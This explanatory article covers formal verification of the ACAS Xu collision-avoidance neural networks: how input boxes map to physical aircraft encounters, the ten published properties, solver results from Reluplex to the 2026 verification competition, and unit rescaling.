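# Input boxes in the verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and why they have physical meaning

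## What is ACAS Xu, and what does it mean to verify a network over a box of inputs?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), a standards group of the aviation body RTCA developed it to prevent collisions between the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship, and a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. The system is meant to avoid near mid-air collisions, which Bak and Tran define in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) as a horizontal separation under 500 feet while vertical separation is also lost.

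Computer scientists know ACAS Xu mainly through a set of small neural networks trained to imitate its decision table. These networks became the standard test case for neural network verification, which tries to prove how a network behaves on every input in a given set. For ACAS Xu, that set is usually a box, defined by a lower and an upper bound on each of two angles, two speeds and the distance between the aircraft. Each bound is a physical quantity, so a box describes a class of encounters between two aircraft.

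### The advisories and the score table

The system issues one of five horizontal advisories about once a second. Clear of conflict (COC) means no avoiding turn is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, which would complete a full circle in four minutes. A strong turn changes it by 3 degrees per second, which would complete one in two minutes.

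The system chooses an advisory from a table of scores, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the table is made. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the system picks an action at each step and the next state follows with known probabilities. Dynamic programming then computes a score for every advisory in every state, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. A state has seven variables: the distance, the two angles, the two speeds, the time τ (tau) in seconds until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The grid over these variables has about 120 million points with five scores each, so the table holds 600 million numbers. A measured state rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the scores of the nearest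 one.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping points where the scores vary smoothly, but it still needed over 2 GB. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version that would run on older equipment. Julian and colleagues give a practical target of under 120 MB.

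### From one table to 45 networks

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) proposed replacing the table with a deep neural network, a formula made up of layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The weights and constants are adjustable, and they are the only numbers that need to be stored. The ACAS Xu networks use an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

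In the 2018 work, a single large network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB. Its top-ranked advisory differed from the table's at about 2% of the grid points. Decision trees, the best alternative that Julian and colleagues tried, got more than 6% wrong at sizes up to 100 MB. The network's drawback was that one evaluation took fifty times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second.

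To fix this, they split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine grid values of τ, and gave each part its own small network. Only one network has to run for a given state, and the runtime fell slightly below that of the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which made the networks famous, lists the τ values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds (Bak and Tran have 50 in place of 40). It labels each network N with two indices, the first for the previous advisory and the second for τ, so N₂,₃ is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5.

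Each network has a fixed τ and previous advisory, which leaves five inputs. It has five outputs, one score per advisory. The public networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, or 300 ReLUs each. That gives about 13,300 parameters per network and about 600,000 across all the networks. The small networks in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of small networks in the 2018 paper had a slightly lower probability of near mid-air collision than the table they were meant to replace (1.451 × 10⁻⁴ versus 1.472 × 10⁻⁴), but they reversed the direction of their turns somewhat more often.

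The public networks are not the system that aircraft fly with. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype. RTCA's standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, dates from December 2020, more than three years after the networks became a benchmark, according to the references in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues write that the operational logic relies on large certified lookup tables, and they treat neural networks as a proposed approximation that introduces errors. Neither a fault in a public network nor a proof about one is therefore evidence of how the fielded system behaves.

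### The five inputs

The ranges below are those that Bak and Tran take from the training of the original networks.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | horizontal distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
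| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The greatest distance is ten nautical miles, and 1,200 feet per second is about 710 knots. Both angles increase counter-clockwise when viewed from above, with the ownship flying up the page. A bearing θ of 0 puts the intruder dead ahead, π/2 puts it directly left, −π/2 directly right, and π or −π straight behind. The relative heading ψ describes the direction the intruder is flying, whatever its position. At ψ = 0 the two aircraft fly in the same direction, at π or −π they fly in opposite directions, and at π/2 the intruder flies towards the left of the page. An intruder with θ = 0 and ψ = π is coming head-on. If θ and ψ are both 0, the intruder is ahead and flying the same way, so the ownship catches up with it only if the ownship is faster.

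### Boxes, properties and counterexamples

Write f for one of the networks and x for its five inputs. An input box B, also called a hyperrectangle, is the set of all x for which

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, 5,

where the aᵢ and bᵢ are fixed numbers. As an invented example, let ρ run from 10,000 to 12,000 feet, θ from −0.1 to 0.1, ψ from 3.0 to 3.1, and both speeds from 600 to 700 feet per second. This box contains every encounter in which the intruder is roughly two miles ahead and approaching nearly head-on, with about seven to ten seconds left before the aircraft meet. The bounds vary independently of one another, so the box includes every combination of values within them.

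A property adds a condition C on the output, and it holds if

for every x in B, f(x) satisfies C.

Any input in B whose output violates C is a counterexample and refutes the property. C may cap one score or compare several. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this formula as what the usual specification format can express. The ten published ACAS Xu properties follow the same pattern. They are open-loop properties, meaning that each concerns a single evaluation of the network and leaves out how the aircraft move afterwards.

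Papers on the ACAS Xu lookup table give the best advisory the highest score, while verification papers give it the lowest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also take the smallest output as the advisory. In verification, "the network never advises clear of conflict (COC)" therefore means "the COC score is never the lowest of the five". If the highest score were best, this condition on the scores would only mean that COC is never the worst choice.

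The other convention concerns units. Julian and colleagues trained their networks on inputs rescaled to zero mean and unit range, but people write the properties in feet and radians, so someone has to convert the bounds. The conversion shifts and scales each variable separately, so a box remains a box. This step normally happens outside the network file, and Alberti and colleagues list such unstated transformations among the reasons that what a tool proves can differ from what its user intended.

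### Why testing points does not settle the question

The table is a finite list, so a program can in principle check all 120 million grid points. Because the system always uses the nearest grid point, this covers every state that can occur. But a network computes an output for each input, including those between grid points, and its output there can differ from its outputs at the surrounding points.

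Three ReLUs are enough to show the problem. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = 100 · [max(0, x − 0.50) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.51) + max(0, x − 0.52)].

Tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all give y = 0, but at x = 0.51 the output is 1. The spike is 0.02 wide and lies between two tests. A finer grid would catch it but miss a narrower spike, and in five dimensions the number of grid points grows as the fifth power of the number along each axis. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but five 32-bit numbers have about 10⁴⁸ possible bit patterns, too many to test.

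This is why Katz and colleagues considered an earlier certification method, which ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, insufficient for the networks. Simulation is good at estimating how often something goes wrong under an assumed mix of encounters, but it cannot rule out a wrong output somewhere in a box.

### How a solver searches for a violation

A solver looks for a counterexample, which is an x in B whose output violates C. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current standard format for such queries, in which a simple query consists of bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the competition, the output condition describes the violation. If the property is that COC never has the lowest score, the solver must find an input where the COC score is no higher than any of the other four. If the property is that COC always has the lowest score, the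 solver only needs an input where at least one of the other scores is lower than COC's.

Consider a network with one input and one neuron, y = max(0, 2x − 1), and the property that y is at most 2 for every x between 0 and 2. A violation needs y > 2. The ReLU has two states, and within each of them the network is a plain linear formula:

- Inactive, with 2x − 1 at most 0. Then y = 0, which cannot exceed 2.
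- Active, with 2x − 1 at least 0. Then y = 2x − 1, which exceeds 2 whenever x is greater than 1.5.

The box contains such values. At x = 1.8, for example, y is 2.6 and the property fails. Suppose the box is smaller, with x running from 0 to 1.4. A violation in the active case still requires x above 1.5, which is now outside the box, and the inactive case remains impossible. The two cases cover all the infinitely many points between 0 and 1.4, so no violation exists.

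With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly 10⁹⁰, so a solver cannot check them one by one. Solvers therefore try to avoid splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 1.4, then 2x − 1 is at most 1.8, and this bound alone proves the property. But bounds can be too loose. For y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, each term can reach 1, so adding the bounds gives y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. To prove that y is at most 1.5, a solver has to split the box at x = 0 and bound y on each half.

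The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It allows ReLU equations to be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to fix the state of all the rest. The best tools in the 2026 competition compute bounds on graphics processors and split where the bounds are too loose.

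A query can end in three ways. SAT (satisfiable) means that the solver found a counterexample, so the property is false. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists in the box, so the property is proved. A timeout leaves the question open. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so they expected poor worst-case running times. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, timeouts are no longer an obstacle for the strongest tools. Ladner and colleagues report that three of them settled all 186 combinations of network and property in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

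A method is sound if its SAT and UNSAT answers are always correct, and complete if it can reach one of those answers for every query. A tool that only computes bounds and never splits may be sound, but it is incomplete because it would have to answer "unknown" on the two-neuron example.

A sound verification method can have an unsound implementation. Reluplex is sound in exact arithmetic, but its implementation used floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Roy and colleagues point out that solvers often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although the deployed network also rounds at every step. In 2026, three of the thirteen tools received penalties, which cover wrong answers and missing counterexamples, on the ACAS Xu benchmark.

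A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the reported input. The 2026 rules require that input to lie exactly within the box. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the box, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. An UNSAT answer can't be checked this way because it comes with no input to run. One longer-term goal Ladner and colleagues name is to require solvers to supply a proof with each UNSAT answer.

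## What do the ten published properties say, and what did solvers find?

Katz and colleagues published ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks along with their Reluplex algorithm, and solver developers still test their tools on the same ten. The table gives the published bounds, with ρ in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The network gives the advisory with the lowest score. Each solving time is the total over the networks it covers.

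| | Situation | Bounds | Networks | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 | COC score at most 1,500 | proved on 41 (394,517 s), timeout on 4 |
| φ2 | Same as φ1 | same as φ1 | the 36 whose previous advisory is a turn | COC score not the highest | violated on 35 (82,419 s), proved on 1 (463 s) |
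| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | 42: all except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | COC score not the lowest | proved on 42 (28,156 s) |
| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | the same 42 | COC score not the lowest | proved on 42 (12,475 s) |
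| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | N₁,₁ | strong right lowest | proved (19,355 s) |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592 or −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | N₁,₁ | COC lowest | proved (180,288 s) |
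| φ7 | Large vertical separation | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.141592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | N₁,₉ | neither strong turn lowest | timeout |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | N₂,₉ | weak left or COC lowest | violated (40,102 s) |
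| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | N₃,₃ | strong left lowest | proved (99,634 s) |
| φ10 | Intruder far away | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.131592; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | N₄,₅ | COC lowest | proved (19,944 s) |

Five of the ten properties require a particular advisory or one of two. φ5 and φ9 require a strong turn in a named direction, φ6 and φ10 require COC, and φ8 accepts either COC or weak left. φ3 and φ4 only forbid COC, and φ7 only forbids the two strong turns. Forbidding one advisory is much less strict than requiring one, because the network can give any of the others. A network that gave a weak turn in every head-on encounter covered by φ3 would satisfy the property, however little the turn helped.

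φ1 and φ2 limit the COC score without settling which advisory the network gives. φ1 caps the score at a number, and φ2 requires that at least one other advisory scores worse. A network could satisfy both and still order a strong left turn to avoid a slow aircraft nine miles away.

### φ3 and φ8 as encounters

φ3 bounds all five inputs, so it translates directly into a scene:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
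- Its bearing is within 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, of dead ahead. At 1,800 feet, that puts it at most 108 feet to either side of the ownship's line of flight.
- Its heading differs from the ownship's by between 177.6 and 180 degrees, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way.
- The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more (about 580 knots), and the intruder at 960 or more (about 570 knots).

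The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second and meet in 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. If neither turns, they pass within about 150 feet of each other horizontally, well within the limit for a near mid-air collision, so clear of conflict (COC) would normally be the wrong advisory. Katz and colleagues left out the three networks for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, presumably because COC may well be right with at least a minute left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

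The box is also lopsided. Headings wrap around at π, so those just past head-on are slightly above −π, and the bound ψ ≥ 3.10 excludes them. φ3 therefore covers an oncoming intruder whose course drifts slightly towards the ownship's left, but not one whose course drifts slightly towards its right.

In φ8, the ownship is already in a weak left turn, and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. The intruder is up to ten nautical miles away, at a bearing between −180 and −135 degrees, which puts it behind the ownship and to the right. Its heading is within 5.7 degrees of the ownship's, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The network must output either "weak left", which continues the turn away from the intruder's side, or "clear of conflict". A strong left turn or any right turn violates the property.

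### Open bounds and a double box

φ3 gives no upper limit for either speed or for ψ, and φ4 gives none for the ownship's speed. φ1 and φ2 leave more open: they have a lower bound on distance, one bound on each speed, and no bounds at all on the two angles. The input range of the networks closes these gaps. For φ1, the distance then runs from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, the ownship's speed from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder's speed from 0 to 60, and both angles over the full circle. In other words, an almost stationary intruder is 9.2 to 10 nautical miles away in any direction, while the ownship flies at about 700 knots.

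Without the input range, φ1 would be a different claim, and probably a false one. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network becomes linear, so its output grows without limit unless it is constant or decreasing in that direction. A solver might then refute φ1 with an intruder millions of feet away, a distance that never occurred in training.

φ4 sets ψ to exactly 0, so its box has no thickness in that direction. It covers exactly parallel courses and no others.

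φ6 excludes intruders within 0.7 radians (40 degrees) of dead ahead. The remaining bearings form two separate intervals, one on the left and one on the right, and no single box can contain both without also containing the gap between them. φ6 therefore needs two boxes, and it holds only if it holds on each. Its upper distance of 62,000 feet also lies slightly beyond the 60,760 feet at which the networks' range ends.

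### What Reluplex found in 2017

Before testing the ten properties, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler queries, each a test of whether a given score could reach a given constant. They allowed each solver four hours per query. Among the logic solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimisation package Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

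The real properties took much longer. The runs that finished took about ten days in total. On average, φ4 took five minutes per network, φ3 took eleven minutes, and the successful φ1 proofs took 2.7 hours. φ6 took 50 hours on a single network, and φ9 took nearly 28. Reluplex nested splits at most 69 deep, in φ8, so even there it left most of the 300 ReLUs unsplit.

φ8 and φ2 were the only properties for which Reluplex found counterexamples. Katz and colleagues put the φ8 violation down to a fault that retraining would fix, and judged the φ2 violations acceptable.

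φ7 was the only property that ended without a verdict on any network. It is also the only one that covers the whole input range. Multiplying the widths of each box as fractions of the full ranges shows how far it stands apart. The φ8 box, the next largest, fills about 0.11% of the range. The φ6 boxes together fill about 0.05%, the φ1 box 0.02%, and the φ3 box about one part in 40 million. Size is not the only thing that makes a query hard, since φ9 has a box about as small as that of φ3 and took 150 times as long per network. But φ7 had a domain more than 900 times larger than any other.

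The properties cover little of the input range. φ5 to φ10 concern only five of the 45 networks. By the same arithmetic, proving every property that applies to the other 40 would cover about one five-thousandth of their possible inputs.

### A different kind of domain in the same paper

Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory at every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. The team chose five inputs arbitrarily and tested each with δ set to 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. At three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same even with δ at 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same within 0.025 but changed somewhere within 0.05.

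This domain is a ball in the maximum norm, which is also a box, but its bounds come from a point and a radius. In φ3, a person chose the bounds to describe a head-on encounter and then stated which advisory would be wrong in it. A robustness test instead requires whatever advisory the network gives at the centre. If that advisory is wrong, a proof of robustness shows that the network gives the same wrong advisory throughout the ball.

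A single radius for all five inputs also makes sense only after rescaling, since 0.1 feet and 0.1 radians are not comparable. If the radii refer to rescaled inputs, as seems likely, then 0.1 means about 6,000 feet of distance, 36 degrees of each angle, and 110 or 120 feet per second of speed. These proportions come from the ranges in the training data, not from estimates of pilot or sensor error.

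The paper also defines a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs. This avoids having to choose an arbitrary centre point but doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could prove the global property only for small networks.

### From feet to solver files

The networks in the benchmark take rescaled inputs, so a solver needs the box in the same units. For each input, the conversion subtracts a mean m and divides by a range r:

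u = (x − m) / r.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a software example for engineers, lists the constants. Applying them to φ1 and closing its open bounds gives the following box.

| Input | m | r | φ1 in physical units | φ1 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| θ | 0 | 2π | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
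| ψ | 0 | 2π | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | 0 to 60 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

For the lower distance bound, for instance, 55,947.691 − 19,791.091 = 36,156.6, and dividing by 60,261 gives 0.6. The output needs the same treatment, with a mean of 7.51888 and a range of 373.94992, so the limit of 1,500 becomes

(1,500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.9911.

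*Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, includes these numbers in a complete specification of φ1. The solver nnenum proves the property on N₁,₁ within the tutorial's ten-minute limit, while another solver, Marabou, times out.

φ1 is the only one of the ten that needs the output constants. The other nine compare scores with one another, and shifting and scaling all five scores in the same way leaves their order unchanged. For φ1, a mistake here would be serious. If someone rescaled the inputs but left the limit at 1,500, the property would allow a COC score of about 561,000 in the original units, and the solver would prove something that no one needed to know.

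The scaling can also be built into the network. The first layer computes Wx + b, and since x = m + ru, this equals (Wr)u + (Wm + b). MathWorks starts with networks that take feet and radians, and its code rewrites the first layer this way to match the benchmark. A similar change to the last layer rescales the scores. Both methods give the same query as long as the bounds and the network use the same units.

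The odd distance in φ1, 55,947.691 feet, is 0.6 on the network's scale converted back to feet. The speed limits of 1,145 and 60 correspond to 0.45 and −0.45, and the speed limits of 980 and 960 in φ3 both correspond to 0.3. These bounds have a physical meaning, but whoever wrote them seems to have picked them because they are round on the network's scale, not for a physical reason. The distances in φ3, by contrast, are round in feet.

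The constants also suggest that the cap in φ1 is very loose. If 373.95 is the spread of the training scores, as each input range is for its variable, then no training score exceeded about 380, and φ1 only rules out COC scores above roughly four times that. The distance range of 60,261 is 499 less than the maximum of 60,760, which would mean that the training distances began at 499 feet, above every distance in φ5's box.

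### Faster solvers

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced ReluVal, a tool that works directly on the box, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. When its output bounds are too loose, ReluVal halves the range of one input and tries again on each part. Each part is also a box, so it describes a narrower class of encounters. The parts are independent, so many processor cores can work on them at once.

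On the same machine, Reluplex took 61 hours to check φ6 and ReluVal took 47 seconds. The time for φ10 fell from 6.6 hours to 11 seconds. ReluVal also finished φ1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days without deciding all of them. But ReluVal still took over four hours on φ9, and it was barely faster than Reluplex on φ2.

Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks to test new ways of splitting the input domain. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) cut the domain along slanted planes, choosing each plane so that a particular ReLU stays in one state on each side. Their tool needed fewer pieces than ReluVal on 93.5% of the instances. On one φ1 instance, it proved the property with about 17,500 pieces, against about 620,000 for ReluVal. It finished 90.6% of all instances in under ten seconds and the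 slowest in 146, but each cut takes more computation, and ReluVal was usually faster overall. The slanted pieces are also harder to interpret, because a cut might require a weighted sum of a distance, an angle and a speed to be positive, which doesn't describe an encounter a pilot would recognise.

### ACAS Xu in the yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Developers submit their tools, and the organisers run them on rented hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the 2026 edition ranked thirteen. Networks come in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB. The original VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general logic solvers, and the ACAS Xu properties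 are now also available in VNN-LIB 2.0. The files describe counterexamples, so the φ1 file reverses the published condition and specifies a rescaled COC score above 3.9911.

The competition version of ACAS Xu applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks, including those that Katz and colleagues had left out, and φ5 to φ10 to one network each. That makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The rules allow six hours for the whole set, so each instance has a limit of 116 seconds.

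In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances, and they agreed on 139 proofs and 47 violations. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. CORA solved 184 instances, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each. The results published by Ladner and colleagues include a time for each tool and instance. The instances are numbered but not named, though the verdicts fit an order by property and then by network. The first 45 are all proofs, as expected for φ1, and among the instances that would belong to φ3 and φ4, violations appear exactly where N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ should be.

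On that reading, PyRAT proved φ1 in one to three seconds per network, and in under two minutes for all 45. Reluplex took four and a half days for 41 of them. The hardware differs, so not all of the improvement comes from better algorithms. α,β-CROWN's φ2 proofs each took at most 13 seconds, and PyRAT's at most 26. α,β-CROWN found most of the φ2 violations in about a third of a second, where Reluplex had averaged 39 minutes. These are probably not the newer tools' best times, because the competition stopped awarding points for speed in 2025.

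A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows which instances remain difficult. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds over the whole box, and stops if neither settles the instance. It solved 92 of the 186 instances. It proved more than half of the true φ3 instances, where the box is tiny and the bounds are tight, but it proved φ1 on none of the 45 networks.

The 2026 competition added two sets that use VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express properties of several networks or several inputs at once. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of them. Judging by the names, the isomorphic set compares two networks with each other, and the monotonic set checks whether an output moves in one direction as an input increases. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 isomorphic instances, proving 46 and finding violations in four. All 50 monotonic instances had violations.

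### The revised count for φ2 and the verdict on φ7

Wang and colleagues reported that two of the 35 counterexamples to φ2 from 2017, those on N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, resulted from rounding error and that neither network violates the property. The 2026 results confirm this for N₄,₂, but several tools found a violation on N₅,₃. φ2 therefore fails on 34 of the 36 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, and holds on N₃,₃ and N₄,₂. It also fails on five of the nine networks that the competition added.

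The same results show that φ7 is violated. Wang and colleagues had reported that ReluVal finished checking it in about two and a half hours, but their table of running times does not include the verdict. Of the 47 violations in 2026, φ2 accounts for 39, and φ3 and φ4 for three each, all on the networks that the 2017 tests left out. That leaves two among φ5 to φ10. Katz and colleagues had already refuted φ8 and proved φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10, so the other violation must be of φ7. This means that N₁,₉ advises a strong turn for at least one input, even though the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

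## Why do five sensor variables allow an input domain with operational meaning?

φ7 covers the entire input range of N₁,₉, and a single sentence still describes its domain: the intruder is anywhere within ten nautical miles, at any heading and speed in the range, and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. Few neural networks allow such a sentence. Four conditions make it possible for ACAS Xu:

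- Each coordinate is a named quantity with a unit, so an aviation engineer can read a bound and dispute it.
- The coordinates vary almost independently, so the valid inputs nearly fill a box.
- Someone can say what the right output is over a whole region.
- There are few enough coordinates for a program to cover the space with a grid or split it into pieces.

Only the last of these concerns the number five. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) write a specification as a pre-condition P on the input x and a post-condition Q on x and the output y, so that P(x) implies Q(x, y) for every x and y. In an ACAS Xu property, P is the box. Having named, independent inputs makes it possible to write a sensible P, and knowing the right output makes it possible to write Q. Having few inputs mainly helps the program that checks the resulting property.

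### A random input as an encounter

A random point from the full input range shows why it matters that the variables are named and independent. The decimals of π can serve as random numbers, and taking them five at a time gives the fractions 0.14159, 0.26535, 0.89793, 0.23846 and 0.26433. Each fraction sets the position of one input between its lower bound (0) and its upper bound (1).

| Input | Value | Meaning |
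|---|---|---|
| ρ | 8,603 feet | the intruder is 1.4 nautical miles away |
| θ | −1.474 radians | it is 84 degrees to the right of dead ahead |
| ψ | 2.500 radians | its heading is 143 degrees to the left of the ownship's |
| v_own | 362 feet per second | the ownship flies at 215 knots |
| v_int | 317 feet per second | the intruder flies at 188 knots |

The intruder is almost directly to the right and flies towards the ownship's left rear. If neither aircraft turns, they will be closest in five seconds, about 7,900 feet apart. The intruder will cross the ownship's track 40 seconds after that, more than four nautical miles behind the ownship. An engineer would probably expect clear of conflict (COC) here and could explain why, whereas an image made of random pixel values is just static.

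*DeepSafe* (2017), which tested one of the networks for robustness, reports that ACAS Xu experts looked at inputs where a small change altered the advisory and judged them to be border cases of little interest. Right or wrong, they could make that judgement only because the five numbers described an encounter.

Anyone who knows aircraft can dispute the bounds in the same way, without knowing how the network works. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses φ2 to show how a phrase turns into a box. "Distant and significantly slower" becomes a limit on the distance and one on each speed. φ2 requires an ownship speed above 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed below 60. An intruder at 100 feet per second is also significantly slower than an ownship at 800, but the box excludes that case.

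### Problem space and input space

The network receives rescaled numbers rather than feet or radians. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the problem space, which contains objects that people can interpret, from the input space, which contains the vectors that enter the network. An embedding function e maps the problem space to the input space. Users write specifications about the problem space in the Vehicle language, and its compiler translates them into queries for solvers.

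One example is a neural network that keeps a car on the road in a cross-wind. The network receives two readings of the car's position, each between −4 and 4 metres from the centre of the road, which the embedding e(x) = (x + 4) / 8 scales to between 0 and 1. The safety property assumes readings of at most 3.25 metres to either side. In the input space this becomes an interval from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which means nothing to a road engineer. The specification is written in metres, so people who know the problem but no machine learning can check it.

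A full proof about such a system then has three steps:

1. The car stays on the road if its controller satisfies a certain property in metres.
2. Any network that satisfies the rescaled property gives a controller that satisfies the one in metres.
3. The trained network satisfies the rescaled property.

Solvers such as Reluplex handle only the last step. Theorem provers can handle the first, because it concerns ordinary symbolic code. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for the middle step.

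For ACAS Xu this gap is narrow. The rescaling keeps every box a box and is reversible, so every point in the input space decodes into an encounter. This is unusual. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no answer encoded as 0 or 1. Solvers usually receive the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes values such as 0.005 and 0.97 that correspond to neither answer.

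The previous advisory would have caused the same problem. It has only five possible values, but the single large network that Julian and colleagues trained first takes it as a continuous number, in degrees per second. A box over that input could include a previous advisory of 0.7 degrees per second, which the system never issues. Julian and colleagues removed this input when they split the table to save running time, and as a side effect every point in the input box has a physical meaning.

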